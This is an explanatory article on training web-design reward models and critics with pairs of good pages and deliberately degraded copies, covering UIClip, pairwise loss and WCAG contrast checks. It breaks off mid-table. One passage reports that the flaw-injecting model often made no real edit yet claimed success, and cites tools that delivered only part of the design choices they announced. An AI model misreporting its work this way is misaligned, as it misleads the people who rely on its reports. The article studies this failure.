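# Building web UI preference pairs by deliberately degrading good pages

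## How a working page becomes a labelled pair

A degraded pair consists of a working web page and a copy with one or more known flaws, such as text too pale to read or a button that does nothing. The untouched page is labelled "preferred" because of how the pair was made (a label by construction), so nobody has to compare the two pages. Since 2024 researchers have used such pairs to train and test models that judge web design.

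The model trained on these pairs is usually a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, giving better ones higher numbers. In web design the other model is a page generator, a language model that writes a page's code from a description such as "a checkout page for a bookshop". A reward model can rank several candidate pages so that the user sees only the best one. It can also be used to train the generator. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) had a generator write 32 pages for each description and scored browser screenshots of them with a reward model. They then trained the generator to be more likely to write the top-scoring page than a randomly chosen page from the same batch.

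Some systems add several rewards together. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) combines scores for whether a page runs, how it looks when static and how it behaves in use. *WebGen-R1* (2026) compares its reward for function and appearance with three front-end developers' ratings of 101 generated sites, and reports a correlation of 0.76. Such checks matter because training does not correct flaws that leave the reward unchanged.

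A web page has three kinds of code. HTML holds the content and its structure, CSS sets colours, sizes and positions, and JavaScript determines what happens when someone clicks or types. A browser combines them to draw, or render, the page, and a screenshot is a picture of the page at one moment. A judge, meaning any model asked to score, compare or criticise pages, may receive the code, the screenshot or the running page. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for web coding, uses all three. For small repairs, the judge receives the code and screenshots from before and after the change. For whole generated sites, an agent opens the site in a real browser, clicks, types and writes its own test scripts.

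### The pairwise loss

Training on pairs needs a rule that converts "this page is better than that one" into a correction of the model's scores. The usual rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first page wins, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

```
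P(good page wins) = sigmoid(s_good - s_bad)
loss              = -ln sigmoid(s_good - s_bad)
where sigmoid(x)  = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))
```

If both pages get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the good page scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a single score means little without another to compare it with.

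*UIClip* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which presents an early reward model for interfaces, writes the loss as a ratio of exponentials that reduces to the formula above. The loss is not specific to web pages, and *AndroidFlux* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phones. That paper also trains a model for comparison by splitting each pair into two examples, one marked correct and one incorrect. Degraded pairs can be used for either kind of training.

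The usual test of the result is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the page labelled as better. Guessing gives 50%. The measure also works for a judge that names a winner without giving scores. It ignores margins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

### Why human labels are costly and noisy

People can label the pairs, but this is slow and expensive. In the 2025 designer study, Wu and colleagues found that professional designers ranked 4.8 pairs a minute. At that speed, a million pairs would take about 3,500 hours. In *UIClip*, Wu and colleagues called collecting enough human labels to train a deep model "prohibitively costly".

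Disagreement between human judges is a worse problem than cost. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people with varying design experience judge the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens. Participants earned $15.55 an hour and took two and a half to four hours each, so a single judgment cost only 6 to 10 cents. But two participants picked the same screen just 62.4% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement if choices were evenly split. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25.

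More careful raters would probably not remove this disagreement. Peng and colleagues showed 13 of the participants the 106 most evenly split pairs again, and they kept 92.7% of their choices. Their written reasons suggest differences in taste, since some wanted light themes and others dark ones, and some wanted fewer elements and others a more complete screen. Agreement also varied with the type of screen, reaching 72% on forms but only about 54% to 57% on media players and login flows.

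Designers do not agree much better. The 12 designers who rated pairs for *UIClip* reached an alpha of 0.37. In *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional designers scored pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, with an average alpha of 0.368. Agreement was lowest in the 2025 designer study, where researchers in human-computer interaction chose the same page as the designers 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. Pages with obvious flaws had already been filtered out of that study, so the choice was between two passable designs, where taste matters most. In a degraded pair, the two pages differ only by an obvious flaw added to one of them.

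Whoever degrades a page can record the type of flaw, its location and its severity. It would be easier to have a strong model write the preferred page and a weak one write the rejected page, but that leaves the reason for the label unknown. Wu and colleagues also doubt that such pairs help much, since pages so unequal in quality may not teach a model to weigh subtler differences.

### One checkout page, four flaws

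Take a small checkout page with a white background. The first card shows the order, with a grey delivery note and a bordered label reading "Free returns within 30 days", whose text may not wrap. A second card below it holds the pay button. Four copies of the page differ from the original by one line each:

```
1. Pale text
   before:  .note    { color: #767676; }
   after:   .note    { color: #AAAAAA; }

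2. Overlapping cards
   before:  #payment { margin-top: 16px; }
   after:   #payment { margin-top: -40px; }

3. Overflowing label
   before:  .label   { width: 240px; }
   after:   .label   { width: 90px; }

4. Dead button
   before:  payButton.addEventListener("click", submitOrder);
   after:   (line deleted)
```

For the pale text there is a public standard. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the web standards body W3C, require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between ordinary text and its background. W3C's *Technique G18* gives the calculation. Each of the red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, is first divided by 255 and then corrected for the way screens encode brightness:

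```
c = value / 255
C = c / 12.92                      if c <= 0.04045
C = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055) ^ 2.4    otherwise

L     = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B
ratio = (L_lighter + 0.05) / (L_darker + 0.05)
```

Here R, G and B are the corrected values, and L is the relative luminance, 0 for black and 1 for white. In a grey the three values are equal and the weights add up to 1, so L is simply the corrected value. The original grey, #767676, has the value 118 in each channel:

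```
#767676:  118/255 = 0.4627   L = 0.1812   1.05 / 0.2312 = 4.54
#AAAAAA:  170/255 = 0.6667   L = 0.4020   1.05 / 0.4520 = 2.32
```

The change lowers the note's contrast from just above the required 4.5:1 to 2.32:1, which would fail even the looser 3:1 limit for large text. The accessibility organisation WebAIM lists the original colour, #767676 on white, as almost exactly 4.5:1. The next lighter grey, #777777, has a ratio of 4.47:1 and fails, because W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* rules out rounding. A script that swapped #767676 for #777777 would create a formal violation that hardly any reader could see, so a good injection has to lower the contrast well below the threshold.

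The negative margin pulls the payment card up over the bottom 40 pixels of the order card. The text no longer fits in the narrower label and runs across the border. The last copy has no visible flaw, but a customer who clicks the button cannot pay.

| Flaw | Judge with the code | Judge with screenshots | Judge with the running page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale text | Can compute the ratio after matching the text to its background | Sees fainter text | Can read both colours from the browser |
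| Overlapping cards | Finds a negative margin, which sound layouts also use | Sees the overlap | Can compare the positions of the two cards |
| Overflowing label | Finds a small width and has to estimate the length of the text | Sees text crossing the border | Can compare the width of the text with that of the box |
| Dead button | Has to notice that a line is missing | Sees two identical pictures | Clicks, and nothing happens |

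A reward model that works from screenshots gives both pages in the fourth pair the same score, whatever its parameters are, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the model learns nothing from the pair. When the pair is used as a test item, any screenshot judge can only guess, which limits the accuracy it can reach. How a button is broken can affect whether the fault is visible. Lei and colleagues either mark buttons as disabled or use a CSS setting that stops them responding to the mouse. Browsers normally grey out a disabled button, so the first method may show in a screenshot, but the second generally does not.

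Other flaws are visible only in the code, such as a heading marked up as plain text but styled to stay large and bold. The page looks the same, but a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind users, no longer announces the text as a heading. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts 19 design principles by where their violations can be detected, with 16 detectable from the HTML and the other three requiring the screenshot.

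### Three ways of injecting a flaw

The crudest method adds random noise to style values. For *UIClip*, Wu and colleagues wrote short scripts that shift colours, text sizes and spacing on a live web page by random amounts, making up to three kinds of change per copy. The method requires no analysis of the page and scales to millions of copies, but it doesn't control how much each change harms the design. On the checkout page, noise might change a 16-pixel margin to -40 pixels, an obvious fault, or to 17, a difference few people would notice.

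Hand-written rules are more selective. Deng and colleagues apply a rule only where the page contains the right structure and already satisfies the relevant principle. They then change a small share of the eligible elements, render the page again and keep the copy only if their detectors find the intended violation and no others. For example, a contrast rule would check that the delivery note has a ratio of at least 4.5:1, change the grey, and check that the new ratio is too low. This approach covers fewer kinds of flaw because a programmer must be able to define each one and a detector must be able to find it.

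The third option is to have a language model edit the code. Lei and colleagues gave a model clean pages and had it inject defects of 11 types, including poor contrast, overlapping text, overflow and loss of interactivity. A model can find the line that makes a particular pay button work, which random noise cannot do. But it can also make an edit with no visible effect, such as changing a colour that a later CSS rule overrides, so the edits need to be checked. Lei and colleagues store the exact inverse of every edit so that a program can restore the original. This proves that the edit is reversible, but not that it made the page worse. They also have people review each case. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* renders the page again after each injection and keeps the flaw only if a second model confirms that it is present and perceptible.

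### Two assumptions

The method's first assumption is that the degraded copy is worse than the original. In *UIClip*, Wu and colleagues assume that the original is "mostly better" and that the exceptions are negligible at their scale. Exceptions do occur. For example, noise that changed the delivery note's colour from #767676 to #5F5F5F would raise its contrast from 4.54:1 to about 6.4:1, and the label would then favour the less readable page.

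The harm from wrong labels depends on where they fall. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, scattered at random over otherwise similar pairs. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the untouched page a 95% chance of winning, which means a lead of ln 19, or about 2.9 points. The model still ranks the pages correctly, and the errors limit only the size of the lead. (In a test set, they would also limit a perfect judge's measured accuracy to 95%.) Errors concentrated in one kind of change do more harm. If a script mostly darkens grey text on white pages, most of those labels are wrong, and more data of the same kind will teach the model more firmly that darker text is worse.

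The second assumption is that the injected flaws resemble the ones that matter, those that generators and human developers produce by accident. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their random changes may not match the mix of flaws in real apps, and that their pairs compare only versions of the same screen, not independent designs. Lei and colleagues tried to make their flaws more realistic by deriving their 11 types from more than 200 real community submissions and the related bug reports. That is a better starting point than a textbook list, but it does not establish how far skill on injected flaws carries over to natural ones.

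The 11 types of error that Lei and colleagues inject do not include missing features or resources that fail to load, such as images and fonts. When they classified the errors in sites that models had generated from scratch, these two types made up roughly 40% to 55% of the total for most models. Missing features are also hard to handle with this method. A script could easily delete the voucher field from the checkout page, but the copy would still look like a good checkout page, and only a judge that knew the customer had asked for vouchers could identify the fault.

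## UIClip: random style changes on 300,000 web pages

UIClip is a small model trained to score designs, mainly using web pages and degraded copies of them. Wu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, released a preprint in April 2024 and the published version that October. The model takes a screenshot and a short description of the screen's purpose, and returns a single score for both the design's quality and how well it fits the description. Nearly all of the training data came from JitterWeb, a set of 2.3 million screenshots that needed no human raters. A much smaller set, BetterApp, supplied comparisons by designers.

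### The JitterWeb pipeline

A headless browser (one without a visible window) opened nearly 300,000 web pages while emulating a phone, a tablet or a desktop computer. The addresses came from MC4, a public dataset of web text. On each page, the browser took a screenshot, ran up to three randomly chosen "jitter functions" one after another, and took another screenshot. A jitter function is a snippet of JavaScript that damages the page's styling or content in a known way. Repeating the process gave several degraded copies of each page and 2.3 million screenshots in total, an average of seven or eight per page including the original.

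Wu and colleagues based the functions on four principles from Robin Williams's *The Non-Designer's Design Book*: contrast, repetition, alignment and proximity. Elements that differ should look clearly different, the same colours and fonts should be used throughout, every element should have a visual connection with something else on the page, and related items should sit together. They left out principles such as error prevention because a single screenshot cannot show whether a page follows them.

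The last column of this table applies each function to the checkout page from the previous section.

| Function | Change to the page | Principles affected | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour swap | Exchanges colours between elements | Contrast, repetition | The pay button turns white and its card turns blue |
| Colour noise | Adds random numbers to red, green and blue values | Contrast, repetition | The grey delivery note turns slightly pink |
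| Font size | Exchanges text sizes between elements | Contrast, repetition | The heading shrinks to the size of the note |
| Text noise | Adds random numbers to text sizes | Contrast, repetition | The label's text grows and overflows its border |
| Text colour | Moves the colour of text towards that of its container | Contrast | The note fades into the white card |
| Background colour | Moves the colour of a container towards that of its text | Contrast | The card turns grey behind the grey note |
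| Spacing | Adds random numbers to margins and padding | Alignment, proximity | The two cards almost touch |
| Complexity | Removes images, text and other styling at random | All four | The product picture disappears |
| Layout | Changes how elements flow, for example from a row to a column | Alignment, proximity | The two cards stand side by side |

The nine functions can be combined into 129 different sets of one, two or three. Seven of the nine affect contrast and only three affect alignment or proximity, so changes to colour and text size dominate the data. None of the functions stops a button from working. The text colour and background colour functions always reduce contrast. The noise functions can raise or lower a value, and Wu and colleagues do not report how large the noise is.

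The functions only work on a page that is open in a browser, so the team could not reuse WebUI, an earlier collection of web screenshots, and had to crawl the pages itself. This also makes the method harder to apply to phone apps, whose source code is harder to obtain.

Each screenshot also needed a text description, since UIClip learns from images paired with text. One model wrote a caption for the original page and another paraphrased it. The degraded copies inherited this caption, because a captioning model might misread a damaged page. A script then added a quality tag and the names of any injected flaws. For the checkout page and its copy with pale text, the descriptions would look roughly like this:

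```
original:  ui screenshot. well-designed. checkout page of a bookshop
copy:      ui screenshot. poor design. bad text contrast. checkout page of a bookshop
```

UIClip tagged every original page "well-designed", although nobody had checked the pages' design. The crawl must have included many ugly pages. This matters less for comparisons within a pair, where the original only has to be better than its degraded copy.

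The released files do not quite match the paper. BigLab's *UIClip (UIST 2024)* (2024), a collection from the research group that published the model, lists 2.47 million screenshots but only 313,000 rows in the paired version of the dataset. The training stage that compares pages directly may therefore have used far fewer examples than the total number of screenshots. Wu and colleagues also describe an 80/10/10 split into training, validation and test data, made by web address so that versions of the same page stay together, but about 97% of the rows in BigLab's *jitteredwebsites-merged-224-paraphrased* are training data.

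### Why the standard CLIP objective falls short

UIClip started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one part for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score for an image and a text is the dot product of their embeddings, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. A picture of a dog and the words "a dog" should get a high score. Wu and colleagues used CLIP B/32, which has 151 million parameters and embeddings of 512 numbers.

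The standard CLIP objective works on a batch of N images and their N descriptions. The model scores every image against every description, and the loss falls as each image's own description outscores the others, and each description's own image does the same. With v for image embeddings and w for text embeddings, Wu and colleagues write it as:

```
L_CLIP = - sum over i of  ln( e^(v_i · w_i) / sum over j of e^(v_i · w_j) )
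         - sum over j of  ln( e^(v_j · w_j) / sum over i of e^(v_i · w_j) )
```

The difficulty is that a training batch rarely contains two versions of the same page. Wu and colleagues report a batch size of 128 and a single pass over the data in the preprint's appendix. With roughly two million training screenshots and eight per page, only about one screenshot in 2,000 would share a batch with another version of its own page. The original CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), was trained with batches of 32,768. That size would have raised the figure to about one in nine, but Wu and colleagues had to fit the training onto their hardware. In a typical batch of 128, the model has to pick out the checkout page's description from among 127 others about bakeries, banks and football clubs. The words "checkout page" are usually enough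 for that, so the model gains little from learning what "poor design" looks like.

### The pairwise objective

For the second stage, Wu and colleagues therefore put the two versions of a page side by side. Both screenshots get a score against the same text, the description with the "well-designed" tag, and the loss is low when the better page scores higher. If v_good and v_bad are the embeddings of the two screenshots and w is the embedding of that text, the objective reduces to the pairwise loss from the previous section:

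```
s_good = v_good · w
s_bad  = v_bad · w

L_pair = -ln( e^s_good / (e^s_good + e^s_bad) )
       = -ln( 1 / (1 + e^-(s_good - s_bad)) )
       = -ln sigmoid(s_good - s_bad)
```

The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s_good. So UIClip is a Bradley-Terry reward model whose score is the dot product of two embeddings, one of a screenshot and one of a sentence that praises it.

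CLIP first scales every embedding to length 1, which keeps the dot product between -1 and 1, then multiplies the result by a factor of up to 100. BigLab's published scoring code uses 100. If the good page has a dot product of 0.31 and the bad one 0.29, their scores are 31 and 29, and the two-point difference corresponds to an 88% chance that the good page wins.

The second stage improved comparisons but made the model much worse at matching screenshots to descriptions. Wu and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all the screenshots for each description, and the correct one scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. On BetterApp, the average fell from 0.385 after the first stage to 0.096 after the second, below the 0.253 of CLIP without extra training. It fell because both screenshots in a pair share a caption, so the pairwise loss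 never requires the model to distinguish a shop from a bank. This is a weakness in a reward model, because a page generator could get a high score for an attractive page that ignores the request.

### How the finished model scores a page

To score a page, a user supplies a screenshot and a caption such as "checkout page of a bookshop". The program puts "ui screenshot. well-designed." in front of the caption and computes the dot product of the text and image embeddings. Because of the prefix, the score reflects how well designed the page is as well as how closely it matches the caption.

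By default, BigLab's code goes a step further and scores the screenshot against a second text as well, in which "poor design" replaces "well-designed". It then reports the sigmoid of the difference:

```
score = sigmoid(s_well_designed - s_poor_design)
```

Scores of 30 and 29, for example, give a result of 0.73. A screenshot that does not fit the caption usually scores lower against both texts, so the effect of the mismatch partly cancels out and the result depends more on quality.

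UIClip can also identify types of flaws, although it cannot generate text. It compares the screenshot with descriptions such as "ui screenshot. poor design. bad text sizing. login screen." If this description scores higher than the same one without "bad text sizing", UIClip reports a problem with text size. It cannot identify the element at fault.

UIClip loses most fine detail because its image encoder accepts only squares of 224 by 224 pixels. The program first shrinks the screenshot until its shorter side measures 224 pixels. On a desktop page 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, this leaves 14-pixel text less than 4 pixels high. UIClip may detect that such text is pale or badly placed, but the words are illegible. The program then slides a window along the longer side and averages the embeddings. A phone screen of 390 by 844 pixels needs three windows, so a flaw that appears in just one of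 them affects only a third of the average.

### BetterApp, the human-rated set

Wu and colleagues collected BetterApp because JitterWeb only compares versions of the same page. They used iOS and Android app screenshots and design mock-ups from VINS, an existing dataset, and added screens that an open language model had written in HTML. A clustering program then grouped screens with similar captions, such as login screens, keeping real and generated screens in separate groups.

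Twelve designers compared random pairs of screens from the same group. Some had up to eight years of industry experience, and others had learned mainly through graduate courses. For each pair, a designer wrote a caption that fitted both screens, chose the better one and ticked the principles behind the choice. If a designer ticked contrast, the losing screen's description gained the words "bad contrast", in the same form as JitterWeb's descriptions.

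The designers produced about 1,200 ratings. Wu and colleagues dropped the pairs that no single caption could describe and split the remaining 892 into 618 for training, 73 for validation and 201 for testing. Krippendorff's alpha, the 0.37 mentioned earlier, was calculated from only ten pairs that all 12 designers rated. If choices split evenly between the two sides, an alpha of 0.37 means two designers would agree on about 68% of pairs.

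That level of disagreement limits the accuracy any judge can reach on this set. If four out of five designers prefer the same screen in every pair, two designers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and a judge that always picks the majority's choice matches 80% of individual choices. If the split varies between pairs but overall agreement is still 68%, no judge can exceed 80%.

### Results in 2024

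For the test, Wu and colleagues used the 201 human-rated pairs and drew 201 degraded pairs from JitterWeb to match. They reported accuracy averaged over both sets:

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.58% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 54.59% |
| UIClip, standard objective on JitterWeb | 65.42% |
| UIClip, then pairwise objective on JitterWeb | 75.12% |
| UIClip, then both objectives on BetterApp | 73.88% |

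The pairwise stage added almost 10 points without any new web pages, which supports the explanation that small random batches had hidden the comparison. CLIP without extra training did worst. For some kinds of flaw, such as dark backgrounds that made the text unreadable, it often preferred the degraded page.

The general models' scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V was OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, and LLaVA was a smaller open one. Each received the two screenshots as a single image, along with the explanation of the four principles that the designers had read. The prompt asked for "left" or "right" and told the model not to explain itself, which probably reduced accuracy. GPT-4V also declined to answer about 10% of the questions. If its reported score counts those as errors, it was right about 57% of the time when it did answer. Later models also scored low on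 UIClip's test data. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.36% for GPT-5 and 53.71% for Claude Opus 4.6.

When the general models had to name the flaws, some listed all four principles for almost every pair. By doing this, GPT-4V found 84.57% of the principles that designers had ticked, but also raised many false alarms. The share fell to 46.58% when Wu and colleagues counted only the pairs where it had also chosen the right screen.

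The best version of UIClip scored much higher on degraded web pages than on human-rated pairs. It got 175 of the 201 degraded pairs right, or 87.1%. Its average of 75.12% across both test sets implies 302 correct out of 402, so it got 127 of the 201 human-rated pairs right, or 63.2%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on that score is nearly 7 points in either direction. The score is clearly better than guessing and not far below the 68% rate at which two designers would agree.

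In the published version, Wu and colleagues break down the BetterApp results, reporting 67.65% for screens generated by a language model and 57.89% for real apps. These percentages fit 46 of 68 pairs and 77 of 133, or 123 of 201 (61.2%) overall. This total is slightly below 63.2%, which suggests that the breakdown is for another version of UIClip, probably the one also trained on human pairs.

Wu and colleagues suggest that generated screens were easier because many had visible defects, whereas professionals had designed most of the real apps. Their other models also did better on generated screens, averaging 56.05% compared with 51.50% on real ones. The gap for UIClip alone could be due to chance, as could its lead over guessing on real apps.

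In the paper, 73.88% is the average accuracy over both test sets for the version that had trained on human pairs, though Wu and colleagues present it on the project page as a drop in accuracy on human-rated examples. That version got five fewer pairs right out of 402, a difference too small to show that human ratings do harm. Wu and colleagues blame a lack of data, and the settings in the preprint's appendix make this plausible. With batches of 256 and a single pass, 618 training pairs fill fewer than three batches, so the model had little chance to learn from the designers.

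### How many copies were no worse than the original?

In the preprint, Wu and colleagues assumed that the number of copies that looked better than their originals was negligible. In the published version, they replaced this assumption with an informal check of 100 random copies, nine of which were about as good as their originals.

The check supports the labels in general, since 91 of the 100 copies were apparently worse. But the nine harmless copies are not negligible, and with a sample of 100, their true share could be between about 5% and 16%. At 9%, JitterWeb would contain around 180,000 harmless copies. A larger crawl would not reduce the share, because the same functions would produce harmless copies at the same rate.

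Copies with harmless changes affect both training and testing. In training, they teach the model to lower a page's score for any change, even one that no reader would mind. JitterWeb has no hard negatives (pages with a harmless change that should not lower the score) to correct this. In the test, about 18 of the 201 degraded pairs would be near-ties. A judge that guessed on those would get about nine wrong, which is about a third of the 26 errors that UIClip made.

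Wu and colleagues do not report which functions produced the nine. The two functions that always reduce contrast are unlikely sources unless the change was tiny. Random noise and the complexity function are more likely. Deleting a few elements at random could well improve a crawled page full of banners and pop-ups.

### Limits of the approach

The mix of flaws in JitterWeb depends on the list of functions. Wu and colleagues give the example of overly small margins, which may be very common in real apps. Only the spacing function can produce them, and the crawler picks it no more often than colour swap, which produces a mistake few developers would make. They also note that UIClip may miss problems that depend on understanding the content, such as information in the wrong order, and can misjudge bold designs that break conventions on purpose.

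A more serious limit is that the pairwise loss only compares versions of the same page. Suppose the model added five points to every version of one shop's checkout page and none to another's. The difference within each pair would not change, so neither would the loss. The second stage of training therefore cannot teach the model which shop has the better page, although a reward model has to make that comparison. Any skill at it has to come from the first stage or from CLIP itself. Wu and colleagues built a demonstration in which UIClip ranks five generated pages for the same description, but they did not run a formal user study of it.

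Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, tested UIClip on independent designs, using the 600 pairs of generated phone screens described in the previous section. It predicted individual raters' choices 55.07% of the time, compared with 46.68% for CLIP without extra training and 62.4% agreement between two raters. Training on degraded web pages had helped with a different kind of screen, though the result was only a little better than guessing. The test used the version from the first stage, which had not been trained to compare a page directly with its degraded copy, so it does not show what the pairwise stage would have added. Wu and colleagues also started the reward model in their 2025 designer study from a version trained without human pairs.

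## A critic trained on injected violations of 19 design principles

UIClip's scripts can change a colour or a margin, but a language model reads the page before editing the code, so it can also add flaws that the scripts cannot, such as a sentence that makes customers feel guilty for declining an offer. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Nishi Mehta and colleagues had a large model inject 19 kinds of flaw into generated web pages and check that each one was present. They used the results to train a small critic that names a page's flaws instead of scoring its quality.

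The critic takes the screenshots and HTML of one page at a time and outputs 1 (violated) or 0 (not violated) for each of 19 design principles. It needs no pairwise loss, although every page it trains on is the worse half of a degraded pair. Its labels also make sense outside the pair, unlike the score differences UIClip learned from its pairs, so the critic can list the flaws of two unrelated checkout pages. Mehta and colleagues propose using it to filter training data or to reward a page generator, but they tested only whether it detects flaws.

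### Four families of principles

Mehta and colleagues chose principles that have a published basis and that a model can break by editing a single static page. The violation also had to be visible in the page or its code. These criteria exclude inconsistencies between pages and faults that appear only in use, such as broken keyboard navigation.

The five accessibility principles come from WCAG 2.2. One requires the borders and icons of controls to have a contrast of at least 3:1 with their surroundings. The injected flaw fades the borders of input fields until people with poor sight cannot find the fields. The five deceptive patterns, often called dark patterns, benefit the business and work against the visitor's interests. In confirmshaming, for example, the link for declining a discount reads "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price."

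Six principles come from research on perception and cognition. One of them, Miller's Law, is based on a 1956 paper about working memory and holds that people handle information better when it is split into small groups. A menu of 15 ungrouped items violates it. The last three principles concern visual composition. A typical flaw is a grid of cards with uneven gaps.

### Preparing the pages

Language models that write web pages from scratch tend to repeat a few templates. To get more variety, Mehta and colleagues started from WebCode2M, a large collection of scraped pages. Almost 59% of these were articles or posts, so they used a small language model to sort the pages into 20 subject areas and 20 page types, then sampled evenly to include enough checkout and login pages, where deceptive patterns are common.

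Some flaws only work on pages with certain elements, so before the pages were rebuilt, a script parsed each one and used simple conditions to check which flaws could be added to it. Misdirection, which uses visual emphasis to steer visitors towards the option that benefits the business, needs at least two buttons or similar links. A violation of Miller's Law needs a list, menu, form or grid with at least seven items. The small checkout page from the first section has one pay button and two cards, so confirmshaming could be added to it, but neither of these flaws could.

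An 8-billion-parameter model then rebuilt each page in three rounds. It planned the page, wrote it with a randomly assigned colour palette, layout and mood, and added two to four more sections. The new pages use Tailwind, a CSS toolkit in which short class names control the style. For example, `bg-white` gives an element a white background and `border-gray-300` makes its border light grey. Changing one class name is often enough to inject a flaw.

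The rebuilt pages already had flaws. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a much larger "teacher" model that reads both images and code, recorded which of the 19 principles each page violated. Mehta and colleagues excluded those principles from scoring and did not use the existing flaws as training signals. This left roughly 10 to 18 principles per page, which implies that the teacher found violations of one to nine principles on a typical "clean" page.

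### Inject, re-render, verify

The teacher also made the edits. For each flaw, the pipeline repeats three steps:

1. **Inject.** The teacher receives the page's screenshots, its HTML and instructions for one flaw. It returns the edited HTML and a separate explanation.
2. **Re-render.** A browser draws the edited page and takes new screenshots.
3. **Verify.** The teacher compares the old and new versions and decides whether the intended flaw is present and noticeable.

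If the edit fails the check, the teacher retries up to three times before the pipeline drops that flaw for that page. A script can introduce purely mechanical flaws without a model, for example by changing the attribute that declares the page's language.

The check is necessary because the editing model often added a harmless comment, dummy text or a change too faint to see, and still reported success. The instructions for the affordance flaw, which makes buttons look like plain text, list earlier failures in which the model removed a button's background colour but left its border, rounded corners and hover effect, so it still looked like a button. The revised instructions name every class to remove and require the change on at least three elements.

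*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz et al., 2026) found a similar gap between description and code in ordinary page generation. Two evaluators compared the design choices that five tools announced with the 120 interfaces the tools produced. Counting partly implemented choices as half, the tools delivered 75% of what they had announced overall, and 66% on tasks about interactive behaviour.

The teacher's explanation stays out of the HTML because the critic later reads that HTML. A comment about low-contrast borders, for example, could let the critic identify the flaw without examining the design. Mehta and colleagues also banned telltale words from tooltips and hidden labels, but the prescribed class names remain in the code and might still reveal the flaw.

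The pipeline adds flaws in stages, rechecking the earlier ones each time. About 45% of the finished pages have one injected flaw, 22% have two and 33% have three.

### How severe are the flaws?

Mehta and colleagues asked for extreme flaws, since each had to show in a small screenshot. For contrast, their instructions call for at least three "nearly invisible" components. One suggested edit changes the border of an input field on a white background from `border-gray-300` to `border-gray-100`. In Tailwind's standard palette these greys are #D1D5DB and #F3F4F6, and the WCAG formula gives:

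```
border-gray-300 on white:  1.05 / 0.7126 = 1.47
border-gray-100 on white:  1.05 / 0.9541 = 1.10
required for controls:                     3.00
```

The original border already falls far below the 3:1 contrast ratio that WCAG requires. The edit lowers the contrast further, so the pair is ranked correctly, but the labels on the individual pages are less reliable. Unless the teacher noticed the problem during screening, a page with Tailwind's ordinary pale borders is labeled free of contrast flaws even though its input fields fail the standard. In such cases the critic learns how faint a border must look before the teacher flags it, rather than the WCAG threshold.

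### The reward for one page

The critic started as Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a model with about 4 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. It learned by reinforcement learning, with F1 as the reward. F1 combines precision, the share of reported flaws that are correct, with recall, the share of injected flaws that the critic finds:

```
F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

TP = injected flaws reported
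FP = clean principles reported as violated
FN = injected flaws missed
```

Suppose a page has three injected flaws: faded borders, a confirmshaming link and a heading that spills out of its button. During screening, the teacher had already found flaws in spacing and semantic structure (the use of the correct HTML element for each role). That leaves 17 of the 19 principles to score, three violated and 14 clean. The critic flags the confirmshaming, the spilling heading, uneven spacing and too many equally prominent choices, a violation of Hick's Law.

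```
TP = 2   confirmshaming, spilling heading
FP = 1   Hick's Law
FN = 1   faded borders
         (spacing does not count)

F1 = 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67
```

If existing flaws counted as clean, the spacing report would be a second false positive, and the reward would fall to 4/7, or 0.57, even though the flaw is real. Leaving such flaws out of the score avoids this penalty, but the critic then earns no reward for reporting them.

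Accuracy would be a poor reward because an answer of 19 zeros finds no flaws but is still right on 14 of the 17 scored principles, or 82%. Its F1 is 0. During training, the critic writes 16 answers for each page, and the training algorithm (GRPO) makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the 16 rewards averaged 0.5, the answer above would become more likely even though it missed a flaw.

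Every training page contains at least one injected flaw, so an answer that reports no flaws always gets a reward of 0, and the critic never learns when to give that answer. The test pages also have one to three flaws each, so the rate of false alarms on clean pages is unknown.

### Results on 500 pages

Mehta and colleagues trained the critic on 9,251 pages and tested it on 500 others, keeping all versions of a source page in the same set. F1 rose from 36% to 84%, precision from 44% to 94%, and recall from 30% to 76%. If the test pages have the same mix of one, two and three flaws as the whole dataset, they contain about 940 injected flaws. The trained critic would then have found about 715 of them and raised about 45 false alarms, or one for every 11 pages.

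Part of the improvement comes from the model finishing more of its answers. Before training, it gave no usable labels for 20% of the pages, often because it reached the length limit while still reasoning. After training, this fell to 4%. Most of the gain comes from better detection, since F1 would still rise from about 40% to 86% if the unusable answers were left out, assuming flaws were as common on those pages as on the others.

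| Principle | Example of a violation | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accessibility* | | | |
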